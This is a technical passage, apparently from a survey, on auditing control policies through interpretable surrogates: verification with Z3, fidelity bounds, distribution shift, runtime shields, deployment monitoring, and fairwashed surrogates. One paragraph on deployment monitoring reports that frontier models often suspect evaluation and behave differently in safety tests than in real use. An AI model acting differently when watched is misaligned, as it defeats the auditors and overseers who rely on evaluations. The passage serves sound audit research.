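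They found two ways to repair this. One was to add a node, at the top of the tree, that takes a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other was to keep the tree unchanged and make the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took less than five seconds.

The cart-pole proof is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step run and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For a tree with three nodes, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays close to upright from all starting states in which each of the four inputs is within 0.05 of zero. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, verified the same ten steps for surrogates that combine several small trees, with a linear rule to choose between them. Verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336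 seconds with eight, so a more expressive surrogate takes longer to verify.

Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs in a given Atari Pong state could change before the action changed, for both a decision tree and a neural network. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For the network, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had produced no answer for the fifth after an hour. They had trained this network separately on the tree's inputs, because the original network, which the tree imitates, plays from images. The timings therefore compare the tree with the separate network, and the original remained unverified.

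*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same obstacle for a simulated racing car. The driving network had three layers of 600 units, but published tests of the verifier Reluplex covered only networks with up to 300 units per layer. The proofs therefore covered a readable program instead of the network, and showed that there was a limit to how abruptly the program could steer. They were of little practical use because the simulator already restricts steering.

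### How far direct verification has come

Network verifiers have improved a great deal since then. A standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest that allowed 116 seconds for each check. The contest also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

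The properties checked on large networks are narrow, though. For the 138-million-parameter classifier, a tool has to show that slight changes to one particular image can't change the classification. The benchmark that covers a controller's entire state space uses tasks with only two to six state variables. The vision transformers in the contest had two or three layers. On image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the leading tool gave no answer within 1,000 seconds for 5 percent of 60,000 checks.

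Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one wrong result or reported a violation without a valid example. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

An auditor who has the weights of a small controller, such as the two-input braking network, should probably try to verify it directly before relying on a surrogate. Proofs about surrogates are more attractive when the network is too large to verify directly, when the property concerns long runs, or when the auditor can't get the weights.

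### The flaw that the network did not have

Bastani and colleagues also tried the lost game on the original Pong network, and the network did not lose it. They add in a footnote that they had no way of knowing whether it would lose others.

The tree's flaw was therefore not evidence of a flaw in the network, and the later proof for the repaired tree was not evidence that the network was safe. Bastani and colleagues made that proof possible by adding a node to the tree by hand, and the network has no counterpart to that node. A proof about a surrogate can't establish that the audited policy is safe or unsafe unless something else connects the two. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction for small circuits inside language models, where a proof obtained through a surrogate applies either to the surrogate or to a finite list of the original's answers.

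### When a proof carries over

The missing connection is a limit on how much the two models can differ. A safety proof carries over if

1. the difference between surrogate and policy is at most δ in every state of a region that the policy cannot leave during the run, and
2. the surrogate is safe by a margin larger than the worst effect that differences of up to δ can have.

One property to check for the braking tree is that a car doing at most 19 m/s stops before reaching an obstacle that appears at least 30 metres ahead. The tree brakes the car to 14 m/s, lets it coast until the obstacle is 15 metres away, and then brakes again. The last stop takes 14²/16 = 12.25 metres, leaving a margin of 2.75 metres.

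Now suppose a network follows the same rules but starts braking up to δ metres later, at every speed. In the worst case, the car stops δ metres further on. If δ is 2, it still stops 0.75 metres short of the obstacle, so the proof about the tree also holds for the network. If the auditor can only show that δ is at most 3, the proof no longer holds for the network, although the network may well be safe.

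Compare this late network with the one that has the hidden pocket, where it coasts at distances of 20 to 30 metres and speeds of 18 to 19 m/s:

| Model | Agreement with the tree on evenly spread states | Obstacle at 30 m, car at 18.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The tree itself | 100% | stops 2.75 m short |
| Network that brakes 2 m late | 98% | stops 0.75 m short |
| Network with the pocket | 99.75% | hits it at about 4.7 m/s |

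The proof holds for the late network but not for the other one, which has higher fidelity to the tree. The late network disagrees with the tree more often, but only in narrow strips next to the tree's thresholds, where a wrong action loses at most two metres.

The braking car loses two metres only once by starting to brake late. In other systems, small differences accumulate. If each step adds a deviation of δ and the system shrinks existing deviations by 10 percent per step, the total never exceeds 10δ. If the system enlarges them by 10 percent per step, the total after 50 steps can exceed 1,100δ.

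### Why average fidelity is not enough

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to get a guarantee from average fidelity. Their policies steer five simulated drones that exchange messages and capture three targets on a grid. They extracted one decision tree per drone, with an average fidelity of 97.9 percent, and used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities of events in a model, to find the risk of a collision. The risk was 0.3 percent per run, below the allowed 1 percent.

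Farooq and Iqbal bound the policy's risk by the surrogate's risk plus Hε, the highest possible chance of any disagreement in a run of H steps. With 200 steps, this gives

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

which says nothing about a probability, since no probability exceeds 1. Counting the possible disagreements of all five drones would make the bound larger still. To keep even the single-drone bound below 1 percent, the tree could disagree only about once in 28,600 steps.

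Farooq and Iqbal acknowledged that the bound is useless and simulated the original networks instead. In 10,000 runs, the collision rate was 0.2 percent. The trees had predicted this rate well, partly because only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to each other. They were less accurate about how often the drones would capture all three targets, predicting 43.8 percent against 48.2 percent for the networks. The case for the networks' safety therefore depends on the simulation. The PRISM calculation adds little, especially as its model also used estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

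### What can limit the difference in every state

An auditor can't establish such a limit for an arbitrary policy with query access alone, because a pocket could always lie between the queried states. The auditor needs some further fact about the policy.

One useful fact is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Suppose the braking network computes a score and brakes when the score is positive. To check that it brakes everywhere between 13 and 58 metres at speeds of 14 to 19 m/s, the auditor divides this region into squares of 1 metre by 1 m/s and queries the centre of each, which takes 225 queries. Every state in the region is within half a unit of a centre in both inputs. If L is 4 and the score at every centre is above 2, the score can't fall to zero anywhere in the region, so there is no pocket where the network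 fails to brake.

A small enough L is hard to find. *Cocktail* (2021) notes that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. Three layers with a constant of 10 each give 1,000, and the same check would then take about 14 million queries. This product can be far above the network's true constant, and the auditor needs the weights to calculate it. Developers can help by training the network to have a small constant. *Cocktail* does this, then approximates the network with a polynomial whose error has a known limit, and treats the error as an extra disturbance in the safety proof.

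An auditor can also verify directly how much the surrogate's outputs differ from the original policy's. *ReluDiff* (2020), *NeuroDiff* (2020) and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) analyse two neural networks together and bound the difference between them at each layer. *NeuroDiff*, for example, takes a box of inputs and a tolerance, and tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than the tolerance inside the box. *ReluDiff* explains why calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other fails even for identical networks. If both produce outputs from 0 to 10 over a region, subtraction allows differences from −10 to 10, although the true difference is always zero.

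These methods compare two networks with matching layers. With a tree or a linear model, the check is simpler because each region has a known formula. One benchmark in the 2026 contest does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Several linear models approximate the network, each in its own region, and the tool has to prove that

Ax + b + l ≤ π(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

for every input x in the region, where Ax + b is the linear model and l and u are the limits of the allowed error. A safety proof that holds for the linear models with any error between l and u then also holds for the network. The network in this benchmark includes a second network that generates the camera images, so the result still depends on how realistic those images are.

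The surrogate is useful even if the auditor also has to verify the network, because the network then needs only a check on single steps, while the proof about whole runs is done on the simpler surrogate. Network verifiers handle whole runs badly. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the verifiers of the time were ineffective for controllers that run indefinitely in complex systems. The surrogate also suggests what to check. In the braking tree, two regions matter for stopping: distances under 13 metres, and distances of 13 to 58 metres at 14 m/s or more. If a verifier shows that the network brakes throughout both regions at speeds up to 19 m/s, the property holds for the network, and the auditor does not need to measure the surrogate's fidelity.

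An auditor who has the policy's weights can sometimes build a surrogate that behaves identically. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a tree with the same behaviour. Verifying the tree was 21 times faster than verifying the network in Mountain Car and twice as fast in cart-pole. Earlier conversions could produce trees that grew exponentially with the width of the network's layers. Exact agreement can be hard to check for other models too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that comparing two trees is easy, but deciding whether one tree matches a whole ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

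### A statistical substitute

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, settle for a limit that holds with high probability. They studied networks that control a pendulum, a car and a cart-pole from images. These networks have too many inputs to verify, so the surrogates are small networks that read the physical state directly. The surrogates aren't readable, but existing tools can calculate every state the system might reach under their control.

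For each small region of starting states, Geng and colleagues ran the original policy and the surrogate from 60 random starts and recorded the largest distance between the two runs for each start. They took the 58th smallest of these 60 distances as the limit. For a new random start from the same region, the chance that the largest distance exceeds this limit is at most 5 percent. They then widened the surrogate's set of reachable states by this limit and checked whether the result still lay within the goal. A variant instead limits the difference between the two policies' actions and widens the reachable states step by step.

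The table gives the share of safe regions that each method could confirm, with simulation as the reference for what is safe. The last column gives results for a purely statistical method that uses no surrogate.

| Task | Limit on runs | Limit on actions | No surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79% | 41% | 66% |
| Mountain Car | 72% | 27% | 47% |
| Cart-pole | 75% | 72% | 67% |

At least 97.9 percent of the regions that these methods declared safe were safe, so the surrogate did help confirm more of them. Limiting actions works less well because the method must assume the worst difference at every step. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee verification normally provides. A small pocket could fall entirely within the 5 percent.

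### Three uses for a verified surrogate

If the developer has no limit on how much the surrogate differs from the original policy, they can deploy the surrogate itself, so that the proof applies to the system in use. The surrogate may perform worse, as with the half-cheetah tree. If it can't read images, it also needs a separate program to supply its inputs, which in a car would probably be another network. Demanding tasks also make proofs harder. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that linear controllers extracted from a pendulum network became much harder to verify as safe when the network's reward also favoured speed.

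An auditor who has to judge the original policy can use the surrogate to generate test cases. The solver finds a state in which the surrogate fails, and the auditor runs the original policy from that state, as Bastani and colleagues did with the lost Pong game. This takes little effort and needs only query access to the policy and a simulator. Like any check of a surrogate's findings, it misses flaws in the original that the surrogate doesn't share.

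The surrogate can also serve as a runtime check, often called a shield. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a verified program runs alongside the network and takes over when the network's action could lead out of the proven safe region. The program doesn't have to perform as well as the network, because it rarely has control. In the braking example, it would brake whenever the car entered the pocket. The developer needs a sound model of the environment to build the shield, and has to keep the shield running for as long as the system is in use. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) add in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield doesn't certify the policy behind it, and can hide that a later update has made the policy unsafe. An auditor should therefore assess the policy and its shield as one system, and record how often the shield intervenes.

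### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should train a readable model from the start. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so a surrogate that merely explains the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which cases. Keeping both also means troubleshooting two models instead of one.

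Rudin denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, but being able to interpret the results led to real improvements in the data. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

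Rudin also answers several common objections:

- Companies earn money from secret models. Rudin accepts this and sees no way round it except regulation.
- Secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person's real situation does.
- Readable models take more work and expertise to build. Rudin considers this worthwhile when mistakes are costly.
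- Opaque models find patterns that people overlook. Rudin expects that a well-built readable model could find them too.

The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Control policies are also a harder case. The extracted surrogates failed at Seaquest. A readable policy trained from scratch might do better, but these results give little reason to expect that on every task.

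The 90 percent argument is strongest for a judge or patient who gets one explanation and can't test it. An auditor with query access can check each finding on the policy, so a wrong explanation wastes a few queries but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion. Checking helps less with a proof, because a single exception anywhere in the region means the proof doesn't hold for the policy. The exact trees mentioned earlier avoid exceptions, but they may be as hard to read as the networks they replace.

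An auditor can't make the developer start again with a readable model, but they can apply Rudin's weaker proposal and ask how well the best readable policy performs on the same task. If it performs almost as well as the opaque network, the developer should have to explain why the network is worth deploying.

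## Does the surrogate still match in situations the auditor did not sample?

Suppose the developer of the braking network provides only logs from town driving, in which no car exceeds 20 m/s. The four-leaf tree fits these logs perfectly. So does a second tree, which has an extra branch that brakes beyond 60 metres if the speed is over 30 m/s. Tests on the logs can't distinguish the two trees, because both give the same output in every logged state. But at 80 metres and 40 m/s, the network and the four-leaf tree coast, while the second tree brakes.

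Outside the sampled situations, a surrogate's output depends mostly on its form. A tree keeps returning the value of its outermost leaf, and a linear formula continues along its slope. Tree-fitting programs would return the smaller tree here, which happens to be right. But if the network did brake at high speed, the same logs would still produce the same tree, and the auditor would suspect a flaw that the network doesn't have. Neither a high fidelity score nor the 3/n bound can rule out this error, because both apply only to the distribution that the test inputs came from.

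In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. They deliberately chose training strings on which two rules gave the same answer: accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets, or accept if the brackets nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings, so any two agreed on at least 98 percent of them. The networks were then tested on new strings like "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one too early. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these, and another group rejected most of them. A network from the first group would therefore look like an excellent surrogate for one from the second on familiar strings, but would wrongly predict its answers on most of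 the new ones.

A third, smaller group of networks accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't be using that rule on familiar strings, because it would accept half of the ones they should reject. An auditor who fitted a surrogate to the networks' answers on familiar strings would therefore find no sign of the rule.

### Simplified transformers on new brackets and new code

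The most detailed test of how surrogates behave on new inputs comes from Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their surrogates were copies of a transformer in which they simplified one part and left the rest alone. That part was attention, which determines where in the text the network takes information from. At each position, the network compares one list of numbers, the query, with a list for every position it can draw on, the keys. It takes most of its information from the positions that match best. They simplified this step in three ways:

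- Dimension reduction keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a limited number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention takes all the information from the single best match.

They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention requires no data.

The first networks had two layers and learned from 200,000 strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The test was to predict the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. Friedman and colleagues trained three networks and compared each with its simplified copies on familiar and new kinds of strings:

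| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Dimension reduction and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements, other bracket types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New arrangements | Nearly perfect | Clear gap, copies do worse | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Clear gap, copies do worse | Gap, copy does slightly better |

A copy with only four dimensions almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar arrangements. But even a copy with eight dimensions often failed at the deeper nesting levels of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the copies keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose the finer detail needed for new strings.

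Dimension reduction and clustering make the network look less capable on new inputs than it is, which would lead an auditor to raise false alarms. One-hot attention makes it look more capable than it is, which is worse because the auditor would miss real failures on deep nesting. The one-hot surrogate had also passed the test on new arrangements, so a surrogate that matches the network under one kind of shift can still fail under another.

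In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Copies with reduced dimensions agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java, with the largest gaps for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. In the worst case, simplifying a single attention unit cut agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and 61 percent in an unseen language. More deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, possibly because other clues in human-written code reveal which bracket comes next.

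Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The training strings may not contain the features the simplification needs to preserve, in which case adding new kinds of strings should help. Or the network may represent an important feature so weakly that a method which keeps only the largest variations drops it even when the data includes it, in which case more data would not help.

The networks were small, and each copy simplified only one part. The copies also shared nearly all their weights with the original, whereas a tree fitted to a policy's outputs shares none. There is no obvious reason to expect such a tree to do better on new inputs, but these experiments didn't test one.

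### Later attempts to predict the gap

Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's internals can be used to predict how it will treat new inputs. In some networks, attention on familiar strings picked out the positions where the nesting rule was broken, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to new strings as well. An auditor with white-box access could therefore learn something about how a policy will treat new inputs that can't be learned from its answers on familiar ones. But Li and colleagues found this pattern by comparing hundreds of networks trained on a task whose possible rules they already knew, while an auditor usually has one policy and no list of the rules it might have learned.

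Their results also count against the common practice of checking explanations by disabling a component and seeing whether the output changes. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but often changed the answers to new strings considerably. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that looks unimportant in tests on familiar inputs may matter a lot on new ones.

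*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a toy network on inputs that shift by varying amounts from familiar ones. A simplified model of the network's internal activity, fitted once on the familiar inputs, became steadily less faithful as the shift grew. A version that adapted to the shift stayed close to the original throughout. Adaptation is promising where the auditor can observe or anticipate the shift, but it doesn't reveal which shifts will occur.

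Fidelity doesn't always fall. In the house price example, Eshbaugh found that it collapsed for the lowest incomes but hardly changed for the highest. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for current methods. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this limits safety claims, because researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model can conclude only that they did not find one there.

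### A control policy under attack

There is less evidence from control policies. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) explains a policy with a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action with its probability. Each node also includes estimates of reward and risk. In the main test, Navigation 2, an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The graph correctly predicted 63.4 percent of the agent's actions in normal operation and 42.8 percent under attack.

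The lower figure under attack is hard to read as a measure of how a surrogate fares under distribution shift. Besides putting the agent into unfamiliar states, the attack replaced the agent's action with a hostile policy's in some of the high-risk states, at a rate of 50 percent, so some of the actions the graph had to predict may not have been the agent's. Shefin and colleagues also describe building a new graph from the runs under attack, and they averaged each score over five graphs per agent. The lower figure therefore seems to show that attacked behaviour is harder to summarise, but it doesn't show how well the original graph would have predicted that behaviour.

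Even without an attack, the graph was wrong about more than a third of the actions. Three agents with added safety mechanisms scored even lower, between 31.7 and 34.3 percent. The error in estimated risk was about the same with an attack (43.1 percent) as without one (44.5 percent).

In a cleaner test, the auditor would build the graph from normal runs only, then collect the states the agent reaches under attack. In each state, the auditor would query the agent for its own choice of action and compare that with the graph's prediction. This requires only query access and a simulator.

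### When the surrogate does the choosing

An auditor can also cause a distribution shift by using the surrogate to choose among options. Suppose a surrogate predicts how far from an obstacle a car will stop under each of 1,000 controller settings, and the auditor approves the setting with the best predicted distance. A setting can rank first because it is good or because the surrogate overrates it, so the chosen setting is more likely to be overrated than one picked at random.

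Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyse this problem for surrogates that predict the quality of a design, such as a material or a network architecture. If the prediction errors average zero and have a typical size of σ, the expected overestimate for the best-rated of N candidates can reach the order of σ√(ln N), and never exceeds 2σ√(ln N). For 1,000 equally good settings with independent, normally distributed errors, it is about 3.2σ, so a typical error of half a metre makes the best-rated setting look, on average, about 1.6 metres safer than it is.

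A high R² gives no protection. Take 10,000 settings, half of them safe (value 1) and half unsafe (value 0). The surrogate is exactly right about all of them except one unsafe setting, which it rates at 1.1. Its R² is

1 − 1.1² / 2,500 ≈ 0.9995,

and its top choice is unsafe. The reverse also happens. A surrogate that doubles every value has a poor R² but still picks the best candidate, because only the order matters.

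Ordinary held-out tests, which measure errors on randomly chosen candidates, can therefore pass a surrogate whose top choices are badly overrated or reject one whose top choices are not. If the surrogate badly overrates a fraction p of candidates, the chance that the best-rated of N is one of them can be anything from zero to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 63 percent for p = 1 percent and N = 100. Ma and Zhao measured the actual rates on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. In one task, the candidates were 576 settings of a classifier, and two linear surrogates fitted by the same recipe overrated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates. When each surrogate picked the candidate it rated highest from 1,000 random draws, the first never chose a badly overrated one and the second always did. In another task, a cautious surrogate that overrated 4.8 percent of candidates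 would have failed a random test, although its choices were never badly overrated.

Their proposed audit tests the choices themselves:

1. Draw a pool of candidates of the same size and from the same source as in real use.
2. Let the surrogate pick its favourite.
3. Measure the true value of that one candidate.
4. Repeat with fresh pools and count how often the favourite is badly overrated.

By the 3/n bound, about 300 clean rounds limit the rate of such choices to 1 percent. Reaching the same limit for pools of 100 by sampling random candidates would take about 30,000 clean samples, because the rate per candidate would have to be below one in 10,000.

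The smaller version of the audit establishes only that the chosen candidate is about as good as predicted. Showing that it is also close to the best in its pool takes far more evaluations. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of 10 percent, Ma and Zhao calculate that their method needs at least 5,990 true evaluations, and they prove that no other audit design can do fundamentally better. A version of this second audit also best predicted how much value a surrogate's choices lost. Across 432 surrogates, its rank correlation with that loss was between 0.89 and 0.99, depending on the task and training data, while the correlation for R² fell as low as 0.33. With only 120 rounds, the audit's correlation was still between 0.80 and 0.94.

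The result of such an audit applies to one fitted surrogate and one source of candidates. Ma and Zhao treat it as a licence that lapses when either changes. They tested this on surrogates that predict how accurately different network architectures classify images, by switching to two other image datasets. Renewing a licence took 120 true evaluations, as many as issuing the original, and all 24 renewed licences held.

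Their main guarantees cover single choices. They extend to picking the best of several policies from the returns of real runs, but not to judging a change to a policy whose errors affect later decisions. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by using the surrogate only to choose what to test, not to decide what to approve. A mistaken choice then wastes one test run but is not deployed.

### Sampling where surrogates disagree

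The auditor can start with the cases in the original sample where the surrogate and the policy disagreed. Listing the small tree's errors there would have exposed the braking network's hidden behavior, because the errors cluster in one small range of distances and speeds.

To find disagreements outside the sample, the auditor has to query the policy again. The auditor can choose these queries by fitting several surrogates of different forms to the same data and querying the policy where their outputs differ most. The two trees fitted to the town logs differ only beyond 60 metres at speeds over 30 m/s, so a single query there shows which one matches the network. The auditor then adds the answer to the data, refits the surrogates and repeats the process. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) recommends a similar approach for simulations, which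 combines sampling where predictions are uncertain, comparing several families of surrogates, and rechecking selected results on the original simulation.

Querying the policy where surrogates disagree can expose an error only if the surrogates don't all make it. If every surrogate extends the town rule to motorway speeds, they all agree and the auditor sees no reason to query there. The auditor should therefore use some queries on random states from the whole range the policy could meet, including states where the surrogates agree. Measuring fidelity requires a separate random sample, because states chosen for disagreement will usually make the surrogate look worse than it is.

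Ma and Zhao compared ways of choosing training data for a surrogate that will select designs. On a hard task, the surrogate needed 1,800 labelled examples to qualify for a licence when they always sampled where it predicted the highest values, but only 600 when they sampled uniformly. Sampling where the surrogate was uncertain also required among the fewest examples. When they repaired a faulty surrogate, however, correcting its highest predictions first restored the licence after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting random predictions had not restored it after 6,400. For an audit, this suggests covering the range broadly at first and then checking most closely the outputs that the conclusions depend on.

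### Shifted test sets

A shifted test set contains inputs that differ from the fitting data in a known way, such as deeper brackets, another programming language, wet roads or a failing sensor. It is the most direct check for any shift the auditor can name. The auditor only compares the surrogate's outputs with the policy's, so the check doesn't require the right answers, as a test of the policy's performance would.

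The best shifts produce inputs on which explanations that agree on familiar data make different predictions. *Position* (2026) advises keeping the supposed mechanism intact while breaking the shortcuts that could produce the same answers. The string "())(" is a good test for the bracket networks because counting brackets and checking their nesting give different answers. An auditor who thinks that the braking network's decision depends only on distance beyond 60 metres should vary speed at those distances far more than it varies in the logs.

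Results should be reported separately for each shift, because a single average would have hidden the one-hot copy's failure on deep nesting behind its good results elsewhere. A surrogate extended to new inputs also needs to be tested on those inputs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends a surrogate to weighted graphs, a wider class of inputs, and then confirms that it still agrees with the original model on unweighted ones. That check rules out damage to the existing match, but it does not test agreement on weighted graphs.

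### Regions where the auditor makes no claim

The auditor can state where the surrogate's outputs count as evidence, instead of trying to make it right everywhere. For a tree, the simplest method is to store the range of each input among the samples in each leaf. The tree fitted to town logs would then return "no claim" at 80 metres and 40 m/s instead of "coast". With many inputs, separate ranges accept too many situations, because each value can fall within its range even if the combination never occurred in the samples. A limit on the distance to the nearest sample is stricter, but someone has to choose the distance measure and the limit.

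Such limits catch only inputs that look unusual by the chosen measure. The new bracket strings would pass a check on length and symbols, since only the order of the brackets is new. The pocket in the braking network lies well inside the sampled range, so a range check would not flag it either.

The auditor should also report how much of the policy's expected use lies inside the marked regions. A surrogate might match the policy in 99 percent of the states inside those regions, while a fifth of the states the policy encounters in use lie outside them. The 99 percent figure then applies to only four fifths of use, and the surrogate provides no evidence about the rest.

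### Disagreement after deployment

Once the policy is in use, the developer can run the surrogate alongside it and record every state in which their outputs differ. The surrogate never controls anything, and a small tree needs very little extra computation. If the disagreement rate was 0.1 percent in the audit and is 0.5 percent in the first month of use, the audit's fidelity figure no longer applies. The auditor can also use the recorded states to decide where to sample next, if the developer passes them on unaltered.

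Data from real use is especially valuable for language models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), some frontier models often consider that they may be under evaluation, so their answers to audit queries may not show how they behave in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

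A low disagreement rate doesn't mean that the policy is safe, because the log records no disagreement when the surrogate copies the policy's mistakes, as the braking tree does at 80 metres and 40 m/s. A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean danger either, so someone has to examine the states where the two disagree. Monitoring also comes too late for rare and serious failures. In the braking network's pocket, the first logged disagreement could come with a collision. The developer can reduce that risk by starting with a few cars at low speeds and repeating the audit before each extension to new roads or higher speeds.

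## Can an audit rely on a surrogate when the audited party is uncooperative?

For most policies, many interpretable surrogates reach almost the same fidelity, yet they can differ on the property the auditor is checking. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. It complicates even a good-faith audit, and an uncooperative company can exploit it by offering whichever surrogate looks best. The company can also give the auditor different answers from those its users get, which makes any surrogate fitted to the answers the auditor receives unreliable.

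### Two rule lists that disagree

Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, searched for short rule lists that predict whether the defendants in the COMPAS data reoffend within two years. Two of the lists they found are:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | Juvenile felony on record and a felony charge now: yes | Male with a juvenile offence: yes |
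| Second rule | No juvenile misdemeanours and more than three earlier offences: yes | Aged 18 to 20 with no earlier offences: yes |
| Everyone else | No | No |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Gap between groups in the rate of "yes" | 8.3 points | 5.2 points |

The lists are almost equally accurate, but their predictions differ for 32.5 percent of the defendants. List B uses age and sex, and list A uses neither. Even among lists within one percentage point of the best list's accuracy, Mata and colleagues found one whose predictions differed from the best list's in 11 percent of cases.

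These lists predict outcomes, not another model's outputs. High fidelity does restrict how far surrogates can differ: if two of them each match a model on 95 percent of inputs, they can't disagree with each other on more than 10 percent. But a few disagreements can have a large effect on a comparison between groups. If a surrogate disagrees with the model on a fraction ε of people, and the smaller group makes up a fraction s of them, then

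|model's gap − surrogate's gap| ≤ ε / s.

In the worst case, all the disagreements between the surrogate and the model fall in the smaller group and point the same way. If the surrogate has 95 percent fidelity and the smaller group makes up a third of the sample, the model could have a gap of 15 points even though the surrogate has none.

Even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with a policy may not show which inputs the policy relies on. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks on the same expert's actions, starting from different random weights. They used a model checker to find networks that reach the same states and take the same action in each. Some of these networks still differed in which inputs influenced their outputs most. A surrogate fitted to their actions would be the same for all of them,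 so it couldn't reveal these differences. The differences can matter once the environment changes, and the team found that a combination of such networks could then be more reliable than a single one.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that accurate surrogates can give conflicting explanations of the same system. An auditor who can query the policy can test it where the surrogates disagree, but one who receives only a single surrogate from the company won't find out that others contradict it.

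### Surrogates supplied by the company

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied how much fairer than its model a supplied surrogate can look. They used four data sets, several types of opaque model and four measures of unfairness. In every combination they reported, there was a logistic regression with less than half the model's unfairness that still matched most of its answers:

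| Data set | Fidelity of the flattering surrogate |
|---|---|
| Income | above 92% |
| Bank marketing | above 96% |
| COMPAS | above 81% |
| Credit card default | above 90% |

A fidelity threshold high enough to exclude these misleading surrogates would also exclude most honestly fitted ones, because surrogates fitted without regard to fairness scored only slightly better.

Testing the surrogates on new people doesn't help much either, because the flattering ones kept similar fidelity and low unfairness on people whose data wasn't used to fit them. They also matched models they had not been fitted to. On the income data, one surrogate agreed with the neural network it was fitted to in 95 percent of cases and with three other types of model in 93 to 95 percent. A company could therefore update its model and keep presenting the old surrogate without a noticeable drop in fidelity.

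### The range test

Aïvodji and colleagues also propose a way to measure the risk. The auditor chooses a type of surrogate and a minimum fidelity, then computes the lowest and highest unfairness that such a surrogate can have. Suppose logistic regressions with at least 95 percent fidelity can have unfairness gaps between 2 and 19 points. If the company presents one with a gap of 3 points, the auditor learns almost nothing about how fair the model is. If the range is instead 15 to 18 points, no logistic regression with that fidelity could make the model look fair.

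Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range on the income data than on COMPAS for fidelity levels from 70 to 98 percent. This agrees with their other experiments, in which high fidelity and low unfairness were easier to combine on the income data.

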